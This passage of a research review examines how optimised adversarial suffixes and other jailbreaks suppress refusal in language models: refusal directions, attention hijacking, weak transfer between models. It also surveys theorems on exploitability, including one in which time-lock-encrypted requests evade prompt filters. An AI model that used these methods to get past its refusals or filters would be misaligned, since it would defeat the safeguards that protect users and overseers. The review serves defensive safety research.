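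The correlation is 1 if the two lists rise and fall together exactly, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. With the poem suffix on Llama-2-7B, H_{p+s} (the model's state for the request and suffix together) had a correlation of 0.95 with H_p (its state for the request alone), so the suffix barely changed the state. With the suffix for points, H_{p+s} was closer to H_s (the state for the suffix alone), with a correlation of 0.78. The suffixes trained on harmful data had even more influence, with correlations above 0.8 with H_s and below 0.3 with H_p. A meaningless suffix of twenty exclamation marks had a correlation near zero.

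These figures come closer to restating the results than to explaining them, although Zhao and colleagues treat them as an explanation. The last hidden state determines how the reply will begin, so if the model is about to refuse with or without the poem suffix, the two states will be similar whatever the reason for the refusal. The correlations show that the suffix for points had changed how the model would respond before it wrote a word, but they don't show how the suffix did this.

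### Whether a numbered list is a feature in the image sense

In the image experiments, a feature was a function of the input that helped predict the right label. Zhao and colleagues instead use "feature" to mean a recognisable style in the model's output. A suffix can control that style without containing anything that predicts whether the model should help.

The two meanings could still coincide. In ordinary training data, requests that call for a list probably get helpful answers most of the time, while refusals tend to be short paragraphs. A cue that a request calls for a list would then predict a helpful answer. An attacker could add that cue to a harmful request without making it any less harmful, so the cue would be a non-robust feature of the kind found in photographs. But Zhao and colleagues didn't measure whether the cue predicts approved conduct. This account would also need to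 explain why the poem suffix failed, since refusals rarely come in verse either. Zhao and colleagues describe the styles they studied as robust features, because people can identify them, and leave open whether suffixes also use non-robust ones.

A simpler explanation is that a numbered list opens with a compliant phrase such as "Here are the main steps", after which the most likely continuation is the steps. A poem can begin in many ways, including with a refusal. Answer format also affects refusal without any optimised suffix. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that models refuse less when they have to answer a multiple-choice question with a letter.

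Fine-tuning experiments by Zhao and colleagues also fit this explanation. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 harmless requests and answers, varying only the style of the answers. The model then gave harmful replies to 0.5% of harmful requests after training on ordinary answers, 4.9% after training on poems, and 72.7% after training on numbered points. Training the model to open every reply with a list may have made it less likely to open with a refusal.

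Researchers could separate the effect of the suffix from that of the opening by leaving out the suffix and supplying the first words of a list themselves. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) made a similar comparison in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* for conventional adversarial suffixes, which are optimised to make the model begin by agreeing. Even when they started every reply with an agreement, many adversarial suffixes produced more harmful replies than a meaningless suffix did, so these suffixes must do more than force a compliant opening. Nobody has reported the same comparison for the suffix that produces numbered points, and until someone does, the opening remains the best explanation of the 67.8%.

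### A direction that controls refusal

Studies of activations bear more directly on what suffixes do. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, examined 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations h over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, and took the difference:

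$$r=\overline{h}_{\text{harmful}}-\overline{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Removing the part of the activations that lies along r largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding r while a model was reading a harmless request made it refuse. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". Removing r hardly changed most models' scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but it lowered accuracy on a test of common misconceptions by one to three and a half percentage points in the largest model of each family.

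These interventions changed the model's internals directly. To see whether an input can have a similar effect, Arditi and colleagues added one adversarial suffix for Qwen 1.8B Chat to 128 harmful instructions. Without a suffix, the activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction, and a random suffix of the same length made little difference. With the adversarial suffix, they closely resembled those for harmless instructions.

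The researchers then examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. An attention head is a component that copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. These heads normally took information from the harmful instruction, but with the adversarial suffix they took it from the suffix instead. Arditi and colleagues note that this analysis covers only one model and one suffix. They also warn that the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, and that the direction might represent another concept, such as harm or danger.

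*Minionese* (2026) recounts that Wollschläger and colleagues later found families of directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because a request is too vague, and found that their directions differ. Steering along any of them still led to much the same trade-off between refusing and refusing too often. The single direction therefore seems to be a good way to control refusal, but an incomplete description of how a model represents it.

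### Suffixes that crowd out the request

Ben-Tov and colleagues studied the shift of attention on a much larger scale. They optimised 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, each against a single harmful request, and combined them with 741 harmful instructions to make nearly 900,000 prompts. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60%.

A chat model's input ends with a few fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's turn. When the researchers prevented these tokens from drawing on the suffix, nearly all the successful attacks failed. Doing the same to other parts of the sequence had much less effect. When they copied the attention outputs at these positions from successful attacks into failed ones, most of the failed attacks succeeded. So the suffix acts mainly through the tokens just before the reply, which fits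 other evidence that safety training acts mainly on a reply's first few tokens.

To measure how much the suffix influences that point, Ben-Tov and colleagues split the attention output Y at the final token into the contributions Y_i of all earlier tokens. The dominance of a group of tokens T is

$$D_T=\frac{\left(\sum_{i\in T}Y_i\right)\cdot Y}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}$$

The dominance scores of all the tokens add up to 1. Suppose the total output is (4, 0), the suffix contributes (3, 1) and everything else contributes (1, −1). The suffix has a dominance of 12/16 = 0.75, and the rest has 0.25. Adversarial suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as any other kind of suffix the researchers tried, including instructions about style and a well-known handwritten attack. In some layers, the adversarial suffixes accounted for nearly all of the output, while the harmful request contributed almost nothing.

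Suffixes that worked on more instructions tended to have higher dominance, with a correlation of 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest. The correlation persisted among failed attacks alone, so dominance isn't just a by-product of a compliant reply.

They also tested a defence that finds the 1% of contributions from the user's text with the strongest attention and reduces them to a tenth of their size. On a set of prompts that had worked about 60% of the time, the success rate fell to 9.3% on Gemma2, 16.3% on Qwen2.5 and 23.7% on Llama 3.1. Scores on tests of general usefulness fell by no more than about two percentage points. This is good evidence that dominance helps to cause the failures. It doesn't show that the defence would withstand a determined attacker, because the suffixes came from attacks on the undefended models, and a white-box attacker could search again with the defence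 in place.

### What predicts success across a million pairs

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, asked which properties of a request and a suffix predict that an attack will work. They optimised 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 request-suffix pairs per model.

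They measured three quantities relative to a refusal direction like the one Arditi and colleagues used. Refusal connectivity is how far the request alone moves the activations along that direction. Suffix push is how far the suffix moves them back, and orthogonal shift is how far it moves them in all other directions. For example, if the first coordinate is the refusal direction and a suffix moves the activations from (5, 1) to (1, 4), the push is 4 and the orthogonal shift is 3.

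The table shows the coefficients from a logistic regression on all three quantities and their interactions. A positive coefficient means that attacks tend to succeed more often when the quantity is larger.

| Quantity | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
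| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

Each coefficient is the change in the log-odds of success when the quantity rises by one standard deviation. For Qwen, a coefficient of 3.05 multiplies the odds by about 21. An attack with a 5% chance of success would have a slightly better than 50% chance if the suffix pushed one standard deviation harder and the other quantities stayed at their averages. The similarity in meaning between two requests poorly predicted whether a suffix for one would work on the other, explaining less than 5% of the variation on every model.

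Pushing the model away from refusal seems to help a suffix succeed. When Ball and colleagues also rewarded the search for this push, the success rate on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to as much as 2.1%. But when they weighted the push too heavily, success fell below its starting level. A suffix evidently has to do more than suppress the refusal direction, such as leave the model able to answer the request.

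These measurements are also a weak test of the superposition account, in which an attack works by slightly activating many unrelated concepts. If that account is right, successful suffixes might produce large shifts in directions other than refusal. They did when Ball and colleagues considered the orthogonal shift alone, but when they also considered the push, the effect was small and its sign varied between models. The result neither confirms nor refutes the account, because the size of a shift doesn't measure how many concepts it involves.

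### Different methods leave different traces

If every attack worked by suppressing the same direction, a detector trained on some attacks should also work on others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested this with 10,800 attempts, using 300 harmful requests, each in its original form and 35 altered forms. They trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to predict from the prompt alone whether an attempt would succeed.

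The probes did well on methods they had seen in training. Linear probes, which classify using a single direction, were right between 77 and 89% of the time on five models. When the researchers left one method out of the training data and tested the probes on it, average accuracy fell to between 41 and 64%, often worse than guessing, on every model except Ministral 8B, which had no specific safety training.

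Kirch and colleagues then used the probes to alter activations. Unaltered, the models complied with 21.0% of plain harmful requests on average. Changes guided by linear probes raised this to 27.8% or lowered it to 15.2%, depending on the direction of the change. Changes guided by small neural networks, which can detect more complicated patterns, raised it to 41.0% or lowered it to 4.8%. They conclude that different jailbreak methods work through different nonlinear features, though they don't rule out universal features that their probes couldn't detect.

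This conclusion is less secure for optimised suffixes than for attacks in general, because only two of the 35 methods came from automated optimisation. Most were handwritten, such as role-play, ciphers and requests for a particular format. The probes may also have relied on identifying the method. Some methods succeed much more often than others, so a probe can predict success fairly well from the method alone, but this doesn't help with methods missing from its training data.

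The findings are also compatible with those of Ball and colleagues, who studied only one kind of attack. Many different causes can stop a model from refusing, and all of them may reduce its activations along the refusal direction. If so, such a reduction would be good evidence that an attack is working but would reveal little about how it works.

### Transfer that mostly fails

Language models learn from heavily overlapping text. If adversarial suffixes exploit features that the models share, as Ilyas and colleagues proposed for image attacks, they should transfer well between models. The first reports suggested that they did.

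Meade, Patel and Reddy, in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), tested whether suffixes transfer between models, using 13 open models. They computed suffixes on the model combinations that had given the best transfer in Zou and colleagues' original work, and measured how much each suffix raised the rate of harmful replies. Some suffixes transferred to models such as Koala-7B and MPT-7B-Chat. But the average increase was close to zero for all six models whose safety training had used preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour replies that people prefer. Suffixes didn't transfer between Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B in either direction, although the two models belong to the same family. Repeating the original experiment on the original models gave similar results to Zou and colleagues', so the two papers' findings differ mainly because Meade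 and colleagues tested more models.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared models from separate training runs that followed the same recipe and found that they were vulnerable to different jailbreaks. Differences in data or design can't explain this. In the terms of the image debate, it looks more like Nakkiran's bugs than like shared features.

The failures of transfer are weaker evidence against shared features because the attacks often failed even on the models they were computed for. On Llama-2-13B, suffixes optimised directly against the model raised the rate of harmful replies by only 4 percentage points on average, and two of the three suffixes had no effect after 24 hours of computation. If a suffix doesn't work on its own model, testing it on others can't show whether they share a weakness. Meade and colleagues claim only that this search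 rarely finds transferable suffixes, not that such suffixes are impossible.

Transfer can also happen without shared features in the data. Vicuna, Koala and Guanaco all descend from Meta's original LLaMA models, so a suffix that works on several of them may exploit something in the weights they inherited. That can't be the whole explanation, since suffixes also transfer to MPT-7B-Chat, which descends from a different model. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes* also found that suffixes optimised on Llama 3.2, which is harder to attack, transferred to Qwen better than suffixes optimised on Qwen transferred to Llama. A search against a well-defended model may have to find a stronger suffix, which then also works on a weaker model.

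Meade and colleagues found that models whose safety training consisted only of fine-tuning on example replies were much easier to attack than models trained with preference optimisation. One, fine-tuned on Llama-2-7B's replies, refused ordinary harmful requests almost as reliably as the preference-optimised models, but adversarial suffixes soon made it comply. Preference optimisation may not explain the difference, however. In a controlled comparison, two versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, one trained with each method on the same data, were about equally easy to attack. The researchers suggest that the amount of data and the size of the model may matter too.

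### Evidence for going around or through

The attention studies mostly suggest that optimised suffixes bypass the model's unwillingness to help with harm rather than making another value outweigh it. The harmful request contributes very little at the point where the reply begins, so little triggers that unwillingness. The request still has some effect, because the model goes on to answer it.

It is less clear whether the model still recognises the harm. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that many kinds of attack substantially reduced the signal along a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that certain critical suffix tokens affected a model's refusal and harm features in similar ways. Both results suggest that attacks interfere with recognition. But Arditi and colleagues mention earlier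 work in which adversarial suffixes hardly changed the representation of harmfulness. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* could reconcile these findings. In that paper, steering models along a harmfulness direction made them treat harmless instructions as harmful, whereas steering them along a refusal direction tended to make them refuse without changing whether they judged the instructions harmful. A suffix could therefore suppress refusal while the model still recognises the harm.

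All of these conclusions depend on whether the measured direction represents harm. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reports that in 71 of its 75 training runs, the last token of the instruction explained the readings along the harm direction, apparently because the harmful and harmless instructions in the data ended differently. A suffix changes the end of the user's message, so a measurement taken there could change for reasons unrelated to harm.

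The suffix for numbered points is the most likely to work through the model's values. It was trained only to evoke a particular kind of helpful answer, and it may have strengthened the model's disposition to be helpful until it outweighed the disposition to refuse. It could equally have changed the opening of the reply without engaging either disposition. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could check whether the suffix still works when they hold the opening fixed, and whether the model's representation of harm stays intact.

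The evidence is also narrow. Apart from the fine-tuning of GPT-4o and a few related models, the experiments on how suffixes work used open models with at most 13 billion parameters, and nearly all the experiments measured refusal. A refusal is a single, easily recognised act that usually begins with a stock phrase. Honesty or fairness affects the whole reply, and may have no single direction that an attacker could suppress or single moment at which a suffix could take over.

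### A wrong-label test for language models

Nobody appears to have run the wrong-label experiment on language models. In the original, a new network trained on attacked photographs with the wrong labels learned to classify ordinary photographs. The language-model version would start with a model that declines harmful requests and helps with harmless ones. Researchers would alter harmful requests until the model helped and harmless requests until it declined, without changing how harmful they were. They would then label each altered request "help" or "decline" to match what the model did, so every label would look wrong to a person.

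They would then train a second model, which has had no refusal training, on only these requests and labels. They would test it on ordinary requests, half of them harmful. The labels could be just "help" or "decline", so the data wouldn't need to include harmful answers. Guessing would match the approved conduct 50% of the time.

| Match with approved conduct | What the second model probably learned |
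|---|---|
| Well above 50% | Cues in the alterations that also predict approved conduct in ordinary requests |
| Well below 50% | To recognise the visible harm and respond in the wrong way |
| About 50% | Nothing useful, or a code that appears only in the alterations |

The last row has no close equivalent in the image experiments. An image attack changes pixels that every picture has, but a suffix adds a string that ordinary requests lack. The second model could learn to tell "help" strings from "decline" strings, which would be no use in the test, where requests have no suffix. Rewording the request would avoid this problem better than adding a suffix.

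A low score would also be harder to interpret than it was for images, because the image networks started with random weights, whereas a language model already has some concept of harm from pre-training. It could quickly learn to help with harmful requests and decline the rest, even if the alterations contained real cues. The researchers would therefore need a comparison model trained on the same requests and wrong labels, but without the alterations. If the model trained on altered requests scored much higher, the alterations must have carried useful information. Two further controls could come from the debate about images. One would use alterations chosen because they fail on other models, which should teach nothing useful. The other would use mistakes that the first model makes without any attack, which would show how much the second model learns just from copying.

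A positive result would mean that refusals depend on fragile cues in the data. Other models trained on similar data would then tend to share the weakness, and developers would have to change what training rewards. A negative result that survived the controls would suggest that the attacks exploit quirks of one model's weights. Retraining might only move the weak spots, but a second model with different quirks could catch many of the attacks that work on the first. The same design could test other values if the labels recorded whether a model admits uncertainty or flatters the user.

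## Theorems: whether every learned disposition must be exploitable

Experiments can show that particular language models have inputs that defeat their training, but it would take a theorem to show that every model must have them. The theorem would have to prove that some input overrides any given learned disposition, however deep. There would then always be an input for an attacker to find by optimising against the weights.

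The claim is false in that form. A program that answers every message with "I can't help with that" never helps with harm, whatever the input. A valid theorem must therefore assume something that excludes this program, and it applies to a useful model only if the model satisfies that assumption.

### Rare errors that lie close to everything

In a space with many dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to any equator one draws. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used a task on spheres to show what this means for classifiers. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions, on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which. They trained a network on 50 million points and tested it on 20 million new ones without seeing an error. They then searched for errors with projected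 gradient descent, returning each point to its own sphere after every step so that the right answer could not change. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was 0.18 away on average, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

Their theorem links the two measurements. If a classifier is right on a fraction p of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

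$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that cuts off a fraction p of a bell curve. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, this gives 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. With an error rate of one in a million it gives about 0.21, so making errors ten thousand times rarer only doubles the distance.

The proof uses the fact that errors covering a given share of the sphere's surface are farthest from the other points when they form a cap around one pole. In 500 dimensions, so much of the surface lies near the equator that even a cap covering 1% of it almost reaches the equator, which puts the cap close to nearly every other point. The same area of errors arranged any other way would be even closer.

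The theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network whose boundary between the spheres is an ellipsoid described by 500 coefficients. The network classifies every point correctly only if all the coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1. Trained on unlimited data, it met this condition and had no adversarial examples. When it was trained on a million points, 325 coefficients fell outside the range. Their effects cancelled so well on random points that the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰, but an attacker could still find errors. When the researchers started the network at a perfect solution and kept training it, the average loss continued to fall but the worst-case loss rose, and adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps.

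Robustness has more room to improve on real images than on the spheres. For handwritten digits, the researchers constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the data and lies 6.59 away from a digit on average. The errors of an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate were only 1.3 away. So geometry would allow a network with about as many errors to be five times as robust.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result for images themselves. If every colour value lies between 0 and 1, the possible pictures fill a cube with one dimension per value. Let U be the highest density that a class of pictures reaches anywhere in the cube, with U = 1 for a class spread evenly over all of it. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, and draw a picture from it at random. The probability that the classifier already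 gets the picture wrong, or that a change of length ε can move it into another class, is at least

$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

The pictures that the classifier assigns to other classes fill at least half of the cube, and when the cube has many dimensions, nearly every point in it is close to any set that large. Only a tiny volume of pictures is therefore safe, and a class with limited density can have only a small share of its pictures in that volume.

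For an evenly spread class and a change of length 1, the formula gives 99.97%, but the result depends heavily on U. If a class of CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072 dimensions, were spread evenly over a slightly smaller cube with sides of 0.9, U would be about 10¹⁴¹, and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 7. The standard limit of 8/255 per colour value allows a length of at most 1.74, and at that length the guarantee disappears once the sides are shorter than about 0.993. Real classes are far more concentrated than that, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. The theorem's definition is also broader than the usual one, because it counts a nearby picture that really belongs to another class.

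Shafahi and colleagues call the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how changes are measured. Dimension alone doesn't determine the answer. Adversarially trained classifiers for digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels withstood much larger changes than those for CIFAR-10, which has about as many dimensions but more complicated pictures. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes bounds that hold even for classifiers that make no errors on ordinary inputs, but these also depend on the geometry of the particular problem, as in the toy case where a shifted A looks exactly like a B.

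One escape that Shafahi and colleagues list, and that matters for language models, is to let a classifier answer "I don't know", so that it can label a small part of the cube and decline the rest. An attacker can still push pictures into the "don't know" region, which makes the classifier less useful, just as needless refusals make a language model less useful.

### The price of a smooth function

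In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) ask how large a network has to be to be both accurate and robust. They measure fragility by a function's Lipschitz constant L, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. If a classifier scores one class −1 and the other +1, an L of 100 means an input change of length 0.02 might be enough to turn one score into the other.

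Suppose that a network with p parameters learns from n examples, each a list of d numbers. The labels contain some noise, the weights are not astronomically large, and the data are spread out in roughly the way that points on a high-dimensional sphere are. If the network fits the examples more closely than the noise should allow, so that it has memorised some of the noise, then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

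$$L \ge \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

With a million examples of 1,000 numbers each, a network with a million parameters has an L of at least about 32. Getting L down to about 1 takes a billion parameters.

The proof compares how many functions a network can express with how likely each one is to fit random labels. A smooth function of many variables stays close to its average on most inputs, so the chance that a given function matches n random labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can express roughly e^p noticeably different functions. For any of them to be likely to fit the labels, p has to be at least about nd/L².

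The law therefore sets a minimum number of parameters for robustness but does not rule it out. Bubeck and Sellke show that n(d + 1) parameters are enough, since a function can store every example and let its value fade smoothly to zero around each one. In what they call a highly speculative estimate, they suggest that a robust classifier for ImageNet needs 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, when existing classifiers had 10⁸ to 10⁹. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports an extension of the law to the loss functions that classifiers commonly use, while *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that, for more general data, about n parameters may be enough.

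The law assumes that a model memorises the noise in its training data, which limits what the law implies for language models. Bubeck and Sellke note that a developer might avoid the law's conclusion by stopping training when the loss reaches the noise level. Stopping early also kept Nakkiran's network for black and white squares robust. When a language model is trained on most of its text only once, it has little opportunity to memorise the noise. A smooth function can also be wrong, so smoothness does not guarantee good values.

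### Behaviour that training makes rare

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the best-known theorem about language models themselves. They treat a model as a probability distribution P over text, and suppose that it is a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

$$P=\alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

Here α is the weight of the bad component before anyone has typed anything. A prompt s changes the odds between the two in proportion to how much likelier the bad component was to produce it:

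$$\text{odds after } s=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

Statisticians measure such evidence in nats, where one nat multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72. Suppose that the bad component starts at odds of one in a million and that each sentence of the prompt adds 0.5 nats in its favour. The odds are even after ln(10⁶)/0.5 ≈ 28 sentences, and about nine more bring them to 99 to 1. If training lowers the starting odds a millionfold, to one in 10¹², the attacker needs about 55 sentences to reach even odds. Each further millionfold reduction requires about 28 more sentences.

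The theorem makes this general. If every sentence drawn from the bad component supplies at least β nats on average, then some prompt of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\ln 4\right)$$

sentences makes the whole model behave almost as badly as that component, with ε for the remaining gap. The proof builds the prompt by letting the bad component write it.

Wolf and colleagues extend the result to common defences, which force the attacker to write a longer prompt but don't prevent the attack. If an instruction to behave well is placed before the user's text, the extra length needed is roughly proportional to the length of the instruction. If the developer samples N replies and shows only the best, the attacker needs ln(N)/β more sentences. With β at 0.5 nats per sentence, that is about 14 more sentences for the best of 1,000 replies. In a conversation, the model's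 own well-behaved replies count as evidence against the bad component, so the attacker has to write more than in a single prompt.

Wolf and colleagues also tried to measure these quantities. Nobody can extract the components of a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy of a Llama 2 chat model to express the opposite of a trait such as agreeableness, and used it as a stand-in for the bad component. They estimated ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20 nats per sentence. At those values, a component with a weight between one in 70 million and one in 10¹³ would take over after one to six sentences. In the agreeableness experiment, prompts written by the fine-tuned copy made the original model disagreeable after about three sentences. The estimated β was five times as large for the chat model as for the base model, and they conjecture from this that safety training may make bad conduct rarer but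 easier to single out.

The theorem's proof requires the model to have a component that keeps behaving badly after every prompt and stays distinguishable from the rest however long the text becomes. The abstract's wording is broader. It says the theorem covers "any behavior that has a finite probability", and a language model normally gives every possible reply some probability. But if a model misbehaves at random in one sentence out of 10¹², whatever came before, no prompt makes the misbehaviour more likely, because there is no lasting bad component to strengthen.

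Real language models do adapt to the text in front of them, which is much of what makes them useful, and pre-training teaches them to infer what sort of author wrote the text they are continuing. If post-training leaves a malicious character in place at a low weight α, the theorem applies, and lowering α further is a poor defence. To withstand prompts of 1,000 sentences at 0.5 nats each, a developer would have to get α below about 10⁻²¹⁷.

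A developer might do better by reducing β. A model could learn that a hateful message from a user is evidence about the user but not about how the Assistant writes. Both components would then give the user's text the same probability, so the text would not change the odds between them. The theorem does not show whether training can achieve this or remove the bad component altogether.

### Prompts that work like programs

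Other theorems concern how much of a model's behaviour an input can determine. In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) proved that vectors placed in front of the input can make a single attention head approximate any continuous function, and bounded the number of vectors needed for a given precision. Like the embedding suffixes of Zhao and colleagues, these vectors can take any values, including ones that no text produces.

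Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, point out that this and similar proofs rely on particular weights, which training may never find. Their own proof needs no training at all. They take a transformer with one attention layer and random weights, and choose a prompt in which each vector stores an example: an input xᵢ and the value yᵢ that the target function has there. For a new input x, attention gives most weight to the stored inputs nearest to it and returns approximately

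$$\frac{\sum_i e^{-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/2h^2}\,y_i}{\sum_i e^{-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/2h^2}}$$

where h sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance. If the prompt stores the values 5, 1 and 7 for the inputs 0, 1 and 2, and h is 0.3, the answer for an input of 1.1 is about 1.07. More examples give a better approximation, though slowly. For a fairly smooth function of ten variables, halving the bound on the error takes a prompt 64 times as long.

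The network in this result is untrained, so it has no values for the prompt to overcome. The prompt contains the whole function, and the network is a general device for looking things up in it. Someone who can feed a transformer arbitrary vectors can therefore make it compute nearly anything, but they have to supply the answers, which is quite different from making a model reveal what it knows.

*Ask, and it shall be given* goes further in one respect by proving that a single finite transformer can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. But this shows only that such a transformer exists, and a model trained as an assistant may not be one. The survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) lists the effectiveness of prompting for discrete functions as an open question.

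A limit on length is enough to prevent text from being universal. With the vocabulary of the small models that Wu and Hilton studied, there are about 5 × 10⁹³ suffixes of twenty tokens. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, ways to answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, so most of those patterns of answers have no suffix that produces them. This gives a defender little protection, since an attacker usually wants one bad answer rather than a particular pattern of a thousand.

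Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, addressed that more modest aim. A function is surjective if every possible output has some input that produces it. They proved that the standard building block of modern transformers has this property. The block normalises its input x, applies some continuous function f to the result, and adds the original input back:

$$g(x)=x+f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

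Normalisation (LN) keeps the input to f within a fixed range, so the output of f has some maximum length M. In one dimension, x + f(LN(x)) runs continuously from very low to very high as x does, so it takes every value in between. In more dimensions, reaching a target y means finding an x for which x = y − f(LN(x)). The right-hand side always lies in the ball around the origin with radius M plus the length of y, so it defines a continuous map from that ball into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this map has at least one fixed point, which is the required input. Each block is therefore surjective, and so is a network made by stacking such blocks.

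Surjectivity alone is a limited threat. A function that returns its input unchanged is surjective, but its output is harmful only if its input is. Jiang and Haghtalab made GPT-2, a language model from 2019, output a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article. The model could not have seen the article, so the information must have come from the input. An attacker who already knows a harmful text gains little by making a model repeat it, but does gain something if a short known opening, such as an agreement to help, makes the model continue with text the attacker didn't know. Jiang and Haghtalab worry more about robots, because an attacker may know exactly which movement would hurt someone. They proved that, for one common design of robot controller, almost every sequence of actions can be produced by some sequence of observations.

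The larger gap is that the proof concerns a model that accepts any vector at every position and gives its output at all positions at once, whereas a chatbot receives tokens and writes its reply one token at a time. Jiang and Haghtalab say that their theorems do not directly cover text attacks. Strict surjectivity is impossible for text. If a model always picks the most likely next token, prompts of up to n tokens cannot produce every reply of n + 1 tokens, because there are more such replies than prompts.

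Suppose training has made a transformer refuse every prompt that anyone could type, but has left its output layer able to express other words. The theorem still guarantees that some vectors would make it say those words, but no user could enter them. Surjectivity therefore doesn't distinguish this harmless model from a dangerous one. The gap between vectors and typed prompts also appeared in practice, when the numbered-points suffix of Zhao and colleagues overcame Llama-2-7B's refusals more often as free vectors than as tokens.

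### Filters that are weaker than the model

A developer who doubts a model's values might filter the prompts it receives. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that no efficient filter can protect every model. They assume that the filter can't see the model's weights, that it runs much faster than the model, and that time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool, exist.

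A time-lock puzzle is quick to make and slow to solve. In the standard version, the solver takes a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. The maker knows the prime factors of n and can take a shortcut. Suppose n is 33, r is 2 and t is 10. The solver needs ten squarings to find the remainder of 2¹⁰²⁴. The maker knows that 33 is 3 × 11, so only the remainder of the exponent after division by 20 matters. For 1,024 that remainder is 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. When n is large enough, nobody knows how to find its factors, and extra computers don't help because each squaring depends on the result of the one before.

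In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request so that decrypting it requires solving such a puzzle. The encrypted request looks like random bits, and the attacker uses it in place of real random bits to sample an innocent-looking message from an ordinary text generator. The message has practically the same distribution as the generator's usual output, so a filter without time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish it from an innocent message. The model in the proof recovers the bits from the message, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

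Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this model is contrived, and the theorem doesn't imply that anyone could send such messages to an existing chatbot. But they argue that flaws which look artificial in theory have turned up in practice before, and cite a 2016 theft of more than 60 million dollars through a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that people had regarded as a theoretical oddity. They also proved stronger versions of the theorem. If the model shares a secret with the attacker, even a filter with far more computing power than the model fails. Another theorem covers filters on the model's output, but its definition of harm depends on solving a puzzle.

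They conclude that intelligence cannot be separated from judgement, so safety requires access to what goes on inside the model. The theorem shows that a guard that uses little compute and lacks such access can't be guaranteed to work for every model. It doesn't show that judgement inside the model would work any better. The model in the proof decodes the harmful request and then obeys it. A model with good values could decode the same request and decline, but the proof doesn't show whether training can produce such a model. The result also doesn't rule out monitors that read the model's activations, or a filter as capable as the model, though developers would then have to align the filter.

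### The argument from unprovability

Apostol Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes a much more sweeping argument in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (December 2025). He adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every truth of mathematics, and concludes that any policy for blocking adversarial prompts will miss some of them.

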